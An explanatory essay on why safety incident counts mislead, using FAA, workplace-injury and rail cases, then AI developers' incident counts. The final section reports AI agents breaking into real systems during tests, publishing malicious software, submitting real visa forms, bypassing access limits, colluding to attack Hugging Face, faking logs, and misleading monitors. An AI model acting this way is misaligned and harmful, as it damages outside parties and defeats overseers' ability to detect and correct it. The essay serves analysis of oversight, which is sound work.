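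Even if the FAA had matched the lists, they would not have been independent. Controllers have an extra reason to file a confidential report about an error their manager already knows of, because the report can protect them from discipline. This would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

The controllers' union, NATCA, defended the lack of checking, saying that it neither needed nor wanted to validate everything because it wanted controllers' own unaltered accounts. This is reasonable for learning how errors happen, but it gives up the chance to find out how many there are.

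### Comparing serious and minor events

When no second source exists, people often compare the numbers of serious and minor events reported, as Reason did for British Airways and Woodward for the English health service. Staff can easily leave a minor slip unreported, but a serious event usually has witnesses or leaves damage, so better reporting should mainly add reports of minor events.

Whether the rise in the controllers' errors looks like better reporting or growing danger can depend heavily on the definition of "serious". Between 2009 and 2010, all errors rose by 53%, but errors in the FAA's category A, in which aircraft kept less than 34% of the required separation, rose only from 37 to 43. That looks like better reporting. But the combined rate of category A and the moderate category B rose by 36%, which looks much more like growing danger. In 2011 the total hardly changed and category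 A rose again, to 55.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of how serious an error was. Airliners carry a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. If it prevents a collision while the aircraft still have more than 66% of the required separation, the FAA's process may not treat the event as high-risk. Officials at the facilities disagreed with this, arguing that the controller had lost control of the situation and the last safeguard had saved the aircraft.

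In hospitals, the person who files the report often chooses the severity. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system* examined 3,142 surgical incidents that staff at a Scottish teaching hospital had reported over more than five years. Staff had put 81 in the most serious category, but 19 of these did not meet the hospital's criteria. Training staff to use the criteria correctly could have reduced the number of "serious" incidents by almost a quarter, even if surgery had become no safer.

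The method also assumes that people nearly always report serious events, which is not always true. In Classen and colleagues' study, as reported by amednews (2011), record reviewers found 14 events that required life-saving treatment and four that ended in death, and the software found another four deaths. The hospitals' voluntary reports contained none of these. Doctors may have attributed some of the deaths to illness, which is easy to do when the patient was already very sick. If serious events go unreported as often as minor ones, a better culture will raise both counts together, just as growing danger would.

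### Planting test events

An organisation can also stage events and count how many of them staff report. Many companies do this with fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Because the company knows how many emails it sent, it can measure the reporting probability directly.

If staff report 20 of 50 test emails, the reporting probability is about 40%. If they also report 120 real phishing emails in the same period, the company has probably received about 300. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 test emails, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%, which would mean between about 220 and 430 real emails.

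The result applies only to real events that are about as easy to notice as the planted ones. An obvious fake will make staff look more alert than they are. Staff may also learn to recognise the tests or warn one another when one arrives. The share they report will then rise even if they miss as many real attacks as before.

Another limitation of planted events, more important for judging safety culture, is that reporting something like a fake email does not involve admitting a mistake. A nurse who would readily report a mislabelled box in a storeroom may not report giving a patient the wrong dose. A hospital could therefore get excellent results from its tests even if staff were too afraid to report most real errors.

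Many events, such as two airliners on a collision course, are also too dangerous to plant as a test of reporting. A simulator is a poor substitute because controllers know they are being watched. Even harmless tests can damage trust if staff think managers are trying to catch them out, and this could reduce the reporting the test is supposed to measure.

### Chance in small counts

Serious near misses are often so rare that chance alone can produce a large percentage change in their number, so it makes sense to consider chance before asking whether reporting or danger has changed.

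If serious near misses are independent events, a plant that records four in a year could have a true average anywhere from about one to ten a year, by the usual 95% standard. If it records nine the next year, the count has more than doubled, but 13 events would divide at least this unevenly between the two years about 27% of the time even if the true average had stayed the same. A count of 400 is much more informative, since it is compatible with a true average from about 360 to 440.

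The rise in the controllers' category A errors from 37 to 55 over two years is a borderline case. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

The choice of starting year matters too. Guzzetti told the Senate that serious runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway and a collision is barely avoided, had tripled from 6 in 2010 to 18 in 2012. Chance would produce such a large difference between two given years only about 2% of the time. But 2010 had the lowest number in seven years:

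| Fiscal year | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious runway incursions | 31 | 24 | 25 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 18 |

The average for the seven years is 17.6, so 2012 was an ordinary year. But the numbers vary more than chance would explain if the underlying rate had been constant. Something probably improved around 2009, when the FAA was carrying out a programme of runway safety measures, and some of that improvement may have been lost by 2012.

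Combining several years of counts reduces the effect of chance. If the plant has 20 serious near misses in five years, its true average is probably between about 2.4 and 6.2 a year, a much narrower range than a count of four in one year gives. But the manager has to wait five years for the answer, and by then the staff, the equipment and the reporting form may all have changed.

These calculations treat events as independent, but many are not. The 147 landings in Southern California entered the count because of a single decision about one permission. Treating them as 147 independent errors would make the rise look far more certain than it was.

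## What happens to counts when managers are judged by them

Comparing two sources of data, or comparing serious events with minor ones, works best when nobody gains from a particular result. Once a count affects a manager's bonus, promotion or next contract, the manager has a reason to change it, and there are usually easier ways to do that than making the work safer.

Social scientists call this problem Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the broader idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law about social statistics such as test scores and crime figures, adding that the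 pressure also distorts the activity being measured. A factory that hides injuries to protect its record illustrates Goodhart's law, and it also illustrates Campbell's if the injured workers get worse because nobody sends them to a doctor.

Suppose the hypothetical plant has 70 near misses a year and records 60% of them, for a count of 42. Its owners offer the manager a bonus for getting the count below 30. The manager could cut near misses to under 50, which might take new equipment and several years. Underreporting or reclassification would be quicker, but neither would make the plant safer. If the manager loses patience with the next few people who file reports and the reporting probability falls to 42%, the count drops to 29. If the manager instead decides that a third of the 42 reports do not describe near misses, the count drops to 28.

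Most of the evidence on these shortcuts concerns injuries, because injury counts can be checked against medical and insurance records. Near misses usually leave no such records, so they should be at least as easy to hide.

### Injuries missing from construction firms' logs

American employers must keep a log of work injuries that need more than first aid, or that lead to time off or restricted duties. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) checked the logs of firms building a large semiconductor factory. Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013) write in *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* that the study covered 37 firms and 2,400 workers, and compared the injuries in the logs with those reported to an insurance programme run by the owner of the site.

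The researchers also measured each firm's safety climate, roughly how seriously its workers think it takes safety. In firms with a poor climate, 81% of the injuries that belonged in the log were missing from it, compared with 47% in firms with a good climate. These figures appear in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a Korean survey that reviews earlier research.

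Somebody had already reported these injuries to the insurance programme, so the gap probably has more to do with how firms kept their logs than with workers keeping quiet. Neither record would include injuries that workers hid from everyone, so the true shares missing could be higher.

If every firm left out the same share of its injuries, the logs would understate the danger but still rank the firms correctly. But if the most dangerous firms leave out the largest share, the logs can reverse the ranking. The table applies the study's percentages to two imaginary firms of equal size.

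| Firm | Injuries that belong in the log | Share recorded | Injuries in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good climate | 100 | 53% | 53 |
| Poor climate | 200 | 19% | 38 |

The firm with the poor climate has twice as many injuries as the other firm but records 28% fewer. A client who hired the firm with the better record would choose the more dangerous one. The logs would rank the firms correctly only if the firm with the poor climate had more than about 2.8 times as many injuries as the other. The study covered a single building site and its percentages are group averages, so the threshold elsewhere could be quite different.

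Workers can also keep injuries from their employers. Probst and Estrada (2010) and Probst (2015) both examined whether safety climate and supervisors' enforcement of safety practices affect how much employees underreport. In the 2015 study, *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, which covered 1,238 employees in 33 organisations, supervisors' enforcement predicted how many accidents went unreported more consistently than safety climate did. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* (2017) compared a survey of 214 hospital employees with the hospital's injury register. The two agreed on only 36% of injuries, and underreporting was linked to a poor psychosocial safety climate, which concerns how well an organisation protects its staff's mental health.

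These studies make it risky to assume that workers are equally likely to report in good and bad workplaces. They do not establish that targets cause any difference, because a workplace can have a poor safety climate without offering bonuses.

### Unreported accidents at Network Rail

Pressure from above is clearer at Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway track. British law required employers to report accidents that kept someone off work for more than three days. According to Network Rail (2011), the rail regulator became concerned about the ratio of lost-time injuries to major injuries. A low ratio is a reason to suspect that lesser injuries are going unreported.

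After discussions with the trade union Unite, Network Rail's chairman asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board to investigate. RSSB (2011) analysed injury data from the company and the industry's safety database, and interviewed staff and contractors. It estimated that 500 to 600 reportable accidents had gone unreported between 2005 and 2010. Rail UK gives the shortfall as 37% to 42%. If that is a share of all reportable accidents, about 1,400 happened and a little over 800 were reported. Global Railway Review (2011) gives a lower figure of around 34%.

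Some reports were missing because people misunderstood what the law required. Arup's *2010/11 Q3 Data Assurance Report* (2011), an independent audit, found that misread classification rules had also made Network Rail's index of deaths and injuries less accurate. But the RSSB review attributed most of the shortfall to staff and contractors who chose not to report because they felt real or perceived pressure and, in some cases, fear. According to Rail UK, the review described this as an unintended consequence of management actions meant to improve safety and make contracting more efficient, which is close to what Campbell's law predicts.

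The role of money is less clear. SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) notes that the company had awarded seven directors bonuses based partly on its safety performance. The review referred only to an "indirect linkage" between accident reporting and the size of individual bonuses, which is far from proof that people hid injuries to increase their pay. A contractor who expects to lose work after reporting an accident has a strong reason to keep quiet even if nobody at the client company receives a bonus.

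### Prizes for low injury rates

Many employers offer workers prizes for safety. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides these schemes into two types. Rate-based schemes reward a low number of recorded injuries, for example by giving everyone $100 after a year without one. Behaviour-based schemes reward actions such as pointing out a hazard.

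GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of manufacturing sites in 2010. It estimated that 25% had a scheme of some kind, with 22% having a rate-based one and 14% a behaviour-based one, so about 11% must have had both. Punishment was more common than prizes, with almost 70% of sites disciplining workers for unsafe behaviour. After an incident, 56% tested people for drugs or alcohol, which gives anyone worried about the result a reason not to report.

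GAO found little research on whether safety incentive schemes suppress reports. Of six studies of these schemes, only two looked at reporting, and both found no relationship. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told GAO that rate-based schemes may discourage reporting. Two studies are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason not to treat the effect as proven.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from cases that somebody uncovered. The House Committee on Education and Labor's *Hidden Tragedy* (2008), a report by staff of the Democratic majority, describes the rebuilding of part of the San Francisco Bay Bridge. The contractor reported an injury rate 55% to 72% below those of other large bridge projects in the bay. It paid workers bonuses, some of more than $1,500, but a whole crew lost them if one member reported an injury. In a crew of 20, one report could cost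 the other 19 workers a total of nearly $30,000. A foreman said everyone was terrified to report anything.

California's safety regulator later cited the contractor for wilfully failing to record at least 13 injuries, but 13 may not be enough to explain the whole gap with other bridges.

Southern California Edison, an electricity company, returned $35 million in safety incentive money it received over seven years, after unreported injuries and illnesses were discovered. Its own investigation found that its incentive scheme "may have discouraged the reporting of some incidents".

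Workers' accounts suggest that prizes matter less than these cases imply. Moore and colleagues surveyed 135 union plumbers and pipefitters, and 36 said they had at some point failed to report an injury. Asked to tick every reason that applied, 26 said the injury was small, nine feared that no contractor would hire them again and five wanted the prize for no lost time. Only one worried that colleagues would lose their prizes. However, only 22% of the workers who received the survey returned it, and few may have worked under a scheme as generous as the one on the bridge.

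Moore and colleagues also describe an earlier study of manufacturing workers by Pransky and others. About 30% of the workers said they had lost work time or had their duties restricted because of an injury, but only 5% had an injury in the official log. The researchers blamed unrealistic goals that senior managers had set for the number of recorded injuries. Without a similar factory that had no such goals, it is hard to know how much of the gap the goals caused.

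Regulators create the same incentive. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) aims many of its inspections at workplaces with high recorded injury rates. It also runs a voluntary programme that exempts model employers from routine inspections. The programme bars these employers from giving workers prizes for low injury rates, but they keep the exemption only if their own recorded rate was below the industry average in at least one of the last three years.

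### Keeping injuries out of the wrong column

An employer can also record an injury in a less damaging category. A broken ankle counts as lost time if the worker stays at home. If the worker comes in the next day and sits at a desk, it counts as restricted duty, and the lost-time total does not rise.

The House Committee on Education and Labor collected several examples of injured employees coming to work despite their injuries. A worker at a pork plant in North Carolina had to return the day after breaking a leg, in a full cast, or lose the job. On the Bay Bridge, colleagues carried a foreman with a badly injured knee onto tugboats for months so that the contractor would record neither lost time nor restricted work. A House review of American railways found that some injured employees had to come in and sit in an empty room.

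Employers can also change an injury's category by influencing how it is treated. A cut closed with stitches goes in the log, but one covered with a bandage counts as first aid and stays out. An association of 5,000 occupational doctors wrote to OSHA that employers routinely pressed doctors to undertreat injuries.

Employers may also leave contractors' workers out of their injury counts. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers, all employed by contractors, and none of the deaths appeared in BP's own injury log. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions.

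These cases come from court charges, regulators, newspapers, unions and testimony to Congress, so they show that the practices exist but not how common they are. Light duty can also be legitimate, since some people recover better at work than at home. A simple precaution is to add lost-time and restricted-duty injuries together, as Yorio and Moore did in their study of mines, so that moving an injury from one category to the other doesn't change the total.

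### Controllers' errors at Dallas/Fort Worth

The best-documented case of reclassification comes from the approach control facility at Dallas/Fort Worth, which guides aircraft into and out of the airport. When two aircraft came too close, managers there had to decide whether to blame the controller, the pilot or both. They could also decide that the aircraft had kept the required distance, which made the incident a "non-event".

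In 1996, the facility's manager began having supervisors take controllers' word for whether they had made an error, although FAA policy required supervisors to replay the recorded radar and voice data. Anne Whiteman, a controller, disclosed the practice to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers. In February 2005, government investigators confirmed that managers had underreported errors for seven years.

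The FAA promised that this would stop. A newer manager ordered staff to replay the data for every suspected error, and the FAA replaced the head of quality assurance. Headquarters also promised surprise visits for two years, but the last one was in June 2005, four months after the investigators' report. After that, officials in Washington and Boston sampled the facility's radar data remotely. They also asked its managers to assess themselves, and the managers reported "100% compliance".

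In 2007 Whiteman and a confidential source complained again. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that managers now investigated suspected errors but often misclassified them. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they misclassified 52 errors and ten deviations, in which an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination. They recorded 39 of these 62 events as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events.

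The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. The investigators found that managers often chose a sensor that showed enough distance between the aircraft and ignored the one that fed the controller's own screen. Managers closed other cases on the grounds that the controller and pilots had coordinated properly, when the recordings showed that they had done so only after the aircraft came too close. They also ignored regional FAA investigators who told them that some of the supposed pilot deviations were obviously controllers' errors.

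Over the same four and a half months in 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations that Dallas/Fort Worth reported (25%) should have been classified as controllers' errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at other approach control facilities. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference. The investigators concluded that the managers had either acted deliberately or been negligent or incompetent, and they considered the evidence of intent compelling.

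The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) explains that the FAA rated controllers' errors by severity and had goals for reducing the serious ones. The agency had no severity rating or reduction goal for pilot deviations in the air, so an event that managers blamed on the pilot dropped out of the number the agency was trying to reduce.

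Fifteen of the 52 misclassified errors belonged in the two most serious categories, so counting only serious events would not have avoided the problem.

Other safeguards also failed. FAA inspectors were supposed to confirm that the pilot was at fault, but they sometimes relied only on the facility's word. If the airline had its own confidential reporting programme, the inspectors passed the case to it. If the programme's officials cleared the pilot, they dropped the matter, and nobody asked the facility to look at the controller again. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction for errors that controllers had made.

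### Why the managers did it

Investigators could not establish a motive for the misclassification at Dallas/Fort Worth and found no evidence that performance pay had contributed, although the case looks like an example of Goodhart's law. The facility was one of more than 125. Its employees' pay rises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, only one of which concerned controllers' errors, so misclassifying a few dozen events would have had a negligible effect on anyone's pay.

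The head of the U.S. Office of Special Counsel said in 2007 that the tendency to blame pilots came from a push by the FAA's top managers. The investigators interviewed people who had attended a national managers' meeting in 2006 about reducing errors, and found no instruction, open or implied, to underreport. If there had been one, other facilities would probably have misclassified events at a similar rate.

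Two of the managers offered a simpler explanation. They believed their job was to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Loyalty to colleagues can lower a count just as a bonus can, so removing the bonus may not be enough to make the count accurate.

In August 2007 the FAA named the facility the region's large approach control facility of the year, partly because of its low error count. The FAA later withdrew the award, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008).

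Auditors then checked 372 pilot deviations and other events elsewhere for similar misclassification, and found only three that should have counted as controllers' errors or as minor losses of separation. They sampled the pilot deviations randomly but picked the other events by judgement, so the result is more reliable for pilot deviations. It suggests that one facility's count can be badly wrong while the national total is roughly right. This is worse for ranking facilities than a uniform error, because a facility that hides its errors moves up the ranking.

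### One decision about a runway in Charlotte

In August 2011 an airliner at Charlotte, North Carolina, abandoned its take-off and moved to a taxiway for maintenance. Part of the plane still stuck out into the protected area around the runway, and controllers then cleared 157 take-offs and landings past it.

The FAA had classified 157 events as runway incursions, which count as controllers' errors when a controller is the cause, but then reclassified all of them as non-events. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, it did so because of how it interpreted the definition of an incursion and because senior officials judged that safety had not been compromised. The auditors described the decision as an inconsistency and did not accuse anyone of manipulation.

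The national count of controllers' errors rose from 1,887 in 2010 to 1,895 in 2011, which looks flat after the previous year's jump. With the Charlotte events, the 2011 count would have been 2,052, a rise of 9%.

It is reasonable not to count a single badly parked aircraft as 157 errors, but the 2010 count included the 147 reclassified landings in Southern California, which also came from a single decision. Leaving out both groups gives 1,740 errors in 2010 and 1,895 in 2011, also a rise of 9%, provided that the 2011 count contained no similar landings. The total looks flat only if the FAA counts the 147 landings in 2010 but leaves out the 157 errors in 2011.

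### Quotas for near-miss reports

Managers who believe that more reports show a better safety culture sometimes set minimum targets for reporting. Suppose a plant has 50 workers and requires each to file one near-miss report a month. It will receive 600 reports a year. If only 100 near misses happen, at least 500 reports must be duplicates, descriptions of ordinary hazards, trivia or inventions.

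A worker who has seen no near misses by the last day of the month will probably report a trailing cable or a colleague without safety glasses. Someone who has seen two real near misses may delay reporting one until the following month. If each report takes 80 minutes to write and process, as Wachter estimated for hospital reports, the 500 surplus reports will take about 670 hours of work a year.

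With so much padding, the count no longer gives even a minimum number of near misses. A plant that files 600 reports under a quota may have had almost no near misses. A rate of serious events per thousand reports, like the one the FAA adopted, would improve as trivial reports accumulated.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives rather than measurements of what quotas have done, and a small reward for reporting may have quite different effects from a quota. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) reports that OSHA prefers rewards for identifying hazards and for helping investigate injuries and near misses. Its examples are modest, such as T-shirts for safety committee members and a party when everyone finishes safety training. The House committee's staff also approved of rewarding people for reporting close calls, provided workers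 trust managers not to punish them.

Rewarding the number of reports can still lead to padding. But a company should usually prefer too many reports to too few, as long as someone can still find the important ones, because a missing report may leave a danger undetected while a useless one mostly wastes time. The company can reduce the risk of padding by rewarding repairs or completed investigations instead.

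### The case for keeping targets

The auditors who followed up the Dallas/Fort Worth case recommended an additional target rather than an end to judging managers by safety numbers.

Their reason was a near collision in July 2007. A pilot under the control of the Atlanta approach facility flew in the wrong direction, and two regional jets at the same altitude came within about 3,300 feet of each other. The FAA would have rated this as serious if a controller had caused it, but because a pilot had, the agency did not measure its severity or check whether similar mistakes were happening elsewhere. The auditors estimated that about a third of 478 pilot deviations in fiscal 2007 would have fallen into the two serious categories.

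The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General therefore urged the FAA to rate pilot deviations too and to set a goal for reducing the worst. Matching targets would also have given managers less to gain by moving an event from one category to the other, although the auditors did not make this argument. The FAA rejected the recommendation, replying that it already considered the seriousness of a violation when it punished pilots.

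Targets also help regulators decide where to spend money. OSHA cannot inspect every workplace, and choosing sites by recorded injury rates is probably better than choosing at random if the rates are reasonably accurate. If dangerous firms hide the most injuries, as on the semiconductor site, inspectors may go to the wrong places.

Some research cited by Moore and colleagues links incentive schemes to fewer accidents and more preventive behaviour. Workers responded better to the schemes when they had good relationships with their supervisors. The results for behaviour are more convincing, because a scheme that rewards low accident counts could lower them by discouraging reporting. A review that OSHA commissioned in 1998 criticised success stories about incentive schemes for this reason.

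### Remedies and whether they worked

The first remedies at Dallas/Fort Worth failed. They were a new policy, one replacement manager and a promise of surprise visits, and the visits depended on headquarters staying interested.

After the second investigation, the FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager, according to AVweb. The investigators noted that the quality assurance manager, who had to decide whether controllers had made errors, was rated by bosses with an interest in a low error count. They recommended taking quality assurance away from facility managers nationwide.

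The FAA made this change in January 2012, almost four years later, when it moved investigations from more than 300 facilities to three regional offices. This removed the local conflict of interest but created a shortage of investigators. At least 300 people had done the work before, many of them presumably part-time. The regional offices had 16 investigators, although the FAA planned to hire more. It expected automatic detection to add 600 to 900 reports a day once the offices reviewed all the data, or about 38 to 56 for each of the 16. Managers at 15 of the 25 facilities that auditors visited doubted that the regional offices had enough staff or local knowledge.

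Moving investigations away from a facility also does not stop more senior staff from reclassifying events. At Charlotte, senior FAA officials made the judgement themselves. To prevent this, an organisation needs an outside body to approve changes of category, or at least a published list of reclassified events so that others can add them back to the count.

Automatic detection makes underreporting harder but does not prevent misclassification. The managers at Dallas/Fort Worth had radar recordings of the events they misclassified. The facility had been a test site for the FAA's new detection software, so the equipment was already in place, but the FAA did not plan to start using it there until 2011. After the investigation, the FAA promised to start sooner. By 2013 the software was running at facilities around the country, but regional staff investigated only cases in which aircraft had kept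 less than 70% of the required distance, so a flagged loss of separation above that threshold could still go uncounted.

Recorded errors at Dallas/Fort Worth rose 70%, from 84 in 2009 to 143 in 2010. Errors at approach control facilities as a whole rose 86% that year, though the Southern California landings inflated that figure. The rise at Dallas/Fort Worth may therefore have had little to do with the scandal, the new managers or better detection.

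There is a stronger case that protecting people who report works, because whistleblowers exposed the misconduct both times, after the FAA's routine oversight had missed it. But AVweb's *…Problems Solved?…* describes harassment of Whiteman, who also lost her job at the approach facility. The FAA's confidential scheme was much safer for controllers, but many of the events reported to it never reached the official database. Protecting reporters therefore helped the FAA learn more but did not make the official count complete.

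Checking employers' reports against other records has worked most clearly for deaths at work. Estimates of how many Americans died on the job each year once ranged from 3,000 to 11,000. Since 1992 the Bureau of Labor Statistics has combined employers' reports with death certificates, compensation records, news stories and police reports. The House Committee on Education and Labor, which harshly criticized the official injury figures, considered the resulting count of deaths much more reliable. An employer that leaves a death out of its own log cannot easily remove it from all the other records. Near misses have no equivalent of a death certificate, so this method can work for them only where an instrument or an outsider records them separately.

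## How AI companies' incident counts come about

AI companies usually store a transcript of each run of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software. The transcript includes the model's written reasoning and the actions it took, so if an agent breaks into the wrong computer, there is normally a detailed record of how it did so. Hospitals and railways mostly lack this kind of record. A nurse, for example, can correct a wrong dose without leaving a trace. But there are far too many transcripts for people to read them all, so a company's incident count depends heavily on which ones it searches and what it looks for.

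### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems.

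All three happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer to find hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude attacked the real one in four separate runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library for programmers, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

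The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic's count was therefore zero until late July, and it might have stayed at zero if OpenAI had said nothing.

Before then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but otherwise software generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If that sample had been one run in 100, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs behind the three incidents.

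The July search was incomplete too. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a batch. The company discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed batch contained a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Without it, a plot of the incidents by month would have made the problem seem to start in April.

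Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and, as Anthropic reported in September, no others of similar or worse severity.

The scan found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is fairly good evidence that few incidents as serious remained in those transcripts. But the second-stage reviewer was itself a Claude model, and AI reviewers can be misled by another model's excuses. Anthropic tested some newer monitors, designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the three July incidents. They would have missed the booby-trapped software because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to classify the episode as a simulation. The company's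 live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The same three events could therefore produce a count of two or three, depending on which monitor was used.

### Counting the same events in different ways

Anthropic counted seven runs as four incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. Counting by cause might give a single failure, since the same firm built all the tests and all of them had internet access by mistake. The FAA faced a similar choice over the 147 landings in Southern California that one decision added to its count.

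The choice of denominator matters even more. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figures in the last row below.

| Search | Runs or transcripts | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
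|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, by September | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

Between July and September, Anthropic found one more run, but the rate fell almost 3,000-fold because most of the extra transcripts came from work in which Claude had no reason to attack anyone. The institute's rate is high partly because it deliberately gave a model internet access and asked it to hack something. None of these figures is a good guide to how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use.

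Anthropic's count of four also excludes the institute's nine runs, even though the model was Anthropic's, because the count covers only Anthropic's own tests. Any developer that counted this way could lower its number by having outsiders do more of its testing.

Anthropic lowered its threshold for disclosure in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a fee or access-token requirement for data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the earlier incidents, so they do not contradict the result of its September scan.

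One of the forms was a US visa application. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy, but when that failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic's total would have risen from four to 24 if each application had been counted as an incident, or to five if the whole episode had been counted as one.

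Near misses in the strict sense are even harder to find in these totals. In August, Anthropic checked its recent internal tests and found several badly configured test environments that models had made use of, though no model had compromised anything outside them. The August post mentions these cases in a sentence, but the count of four does not include them.

### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI published figures of a different kind in March 2026, four months before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They came from an AI monitor that checked agents used by OpenAI's own staff, mainly for writing code. Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

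If there were 20 million sessions, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing what the agents would do, so this figure is not a rate of misbehaviour. A company that tested its agents more aggressively would get more alerts, much as a hospital that warns its staff about a danger gets more reports of it.

People can also disagree about how severe an alert is. One agent that had received hundreds of automated requests for the time began replying with instructions to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate whoever was asking, but some outside readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop.

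OpenAI estimated that the monitor covered more than 99.9% of this internal activity. Out of 20 million sessions, that could still leave nearly 20,000 unmonitored. These came mostly from unusual or local setups, and agents in unusual setups may behave differently from the rest.

The most reassuring result was that the monitor had caught everything employees had reported on their own. As with the overlap estimate described earlier, this would show that the monitor's list was nearly complete only if the two channels were independent, and they probably weren't. Employees and monitors are both likely to notice an agent that deletes the wrong files. If an agent disguises a command so well that the monitor takes it for routine work, a busy programmer will probably miss it too. The monitor could therefore catch everything employees report and still miss most of the well-hidden cases.

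Even with independent channels, a small number of staff reports would leave the monitor's miss rate uncertain. If employees had reported ten events and the monitor had caught all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such events, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it had caught 100 out of 100, it would probably be missing no more than 3%.

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, later found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring.

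The absence of top-level alerts by March also gave little warning of the Hugging Face attack that summer. The attack came from agents taking a hacking test, while the March figures mostly described agents helping programmers. About 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, so even a complete set of transcripts may not be a reliable record.

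OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but it let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the attack only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local also describes a Reuters report that connected OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Any count based on the investigators' 18 days would have left out the hijacking.

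### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Yet at a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the office said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold".

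Three of the four categories in the law's definition of an incident require actual harm. They cover death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

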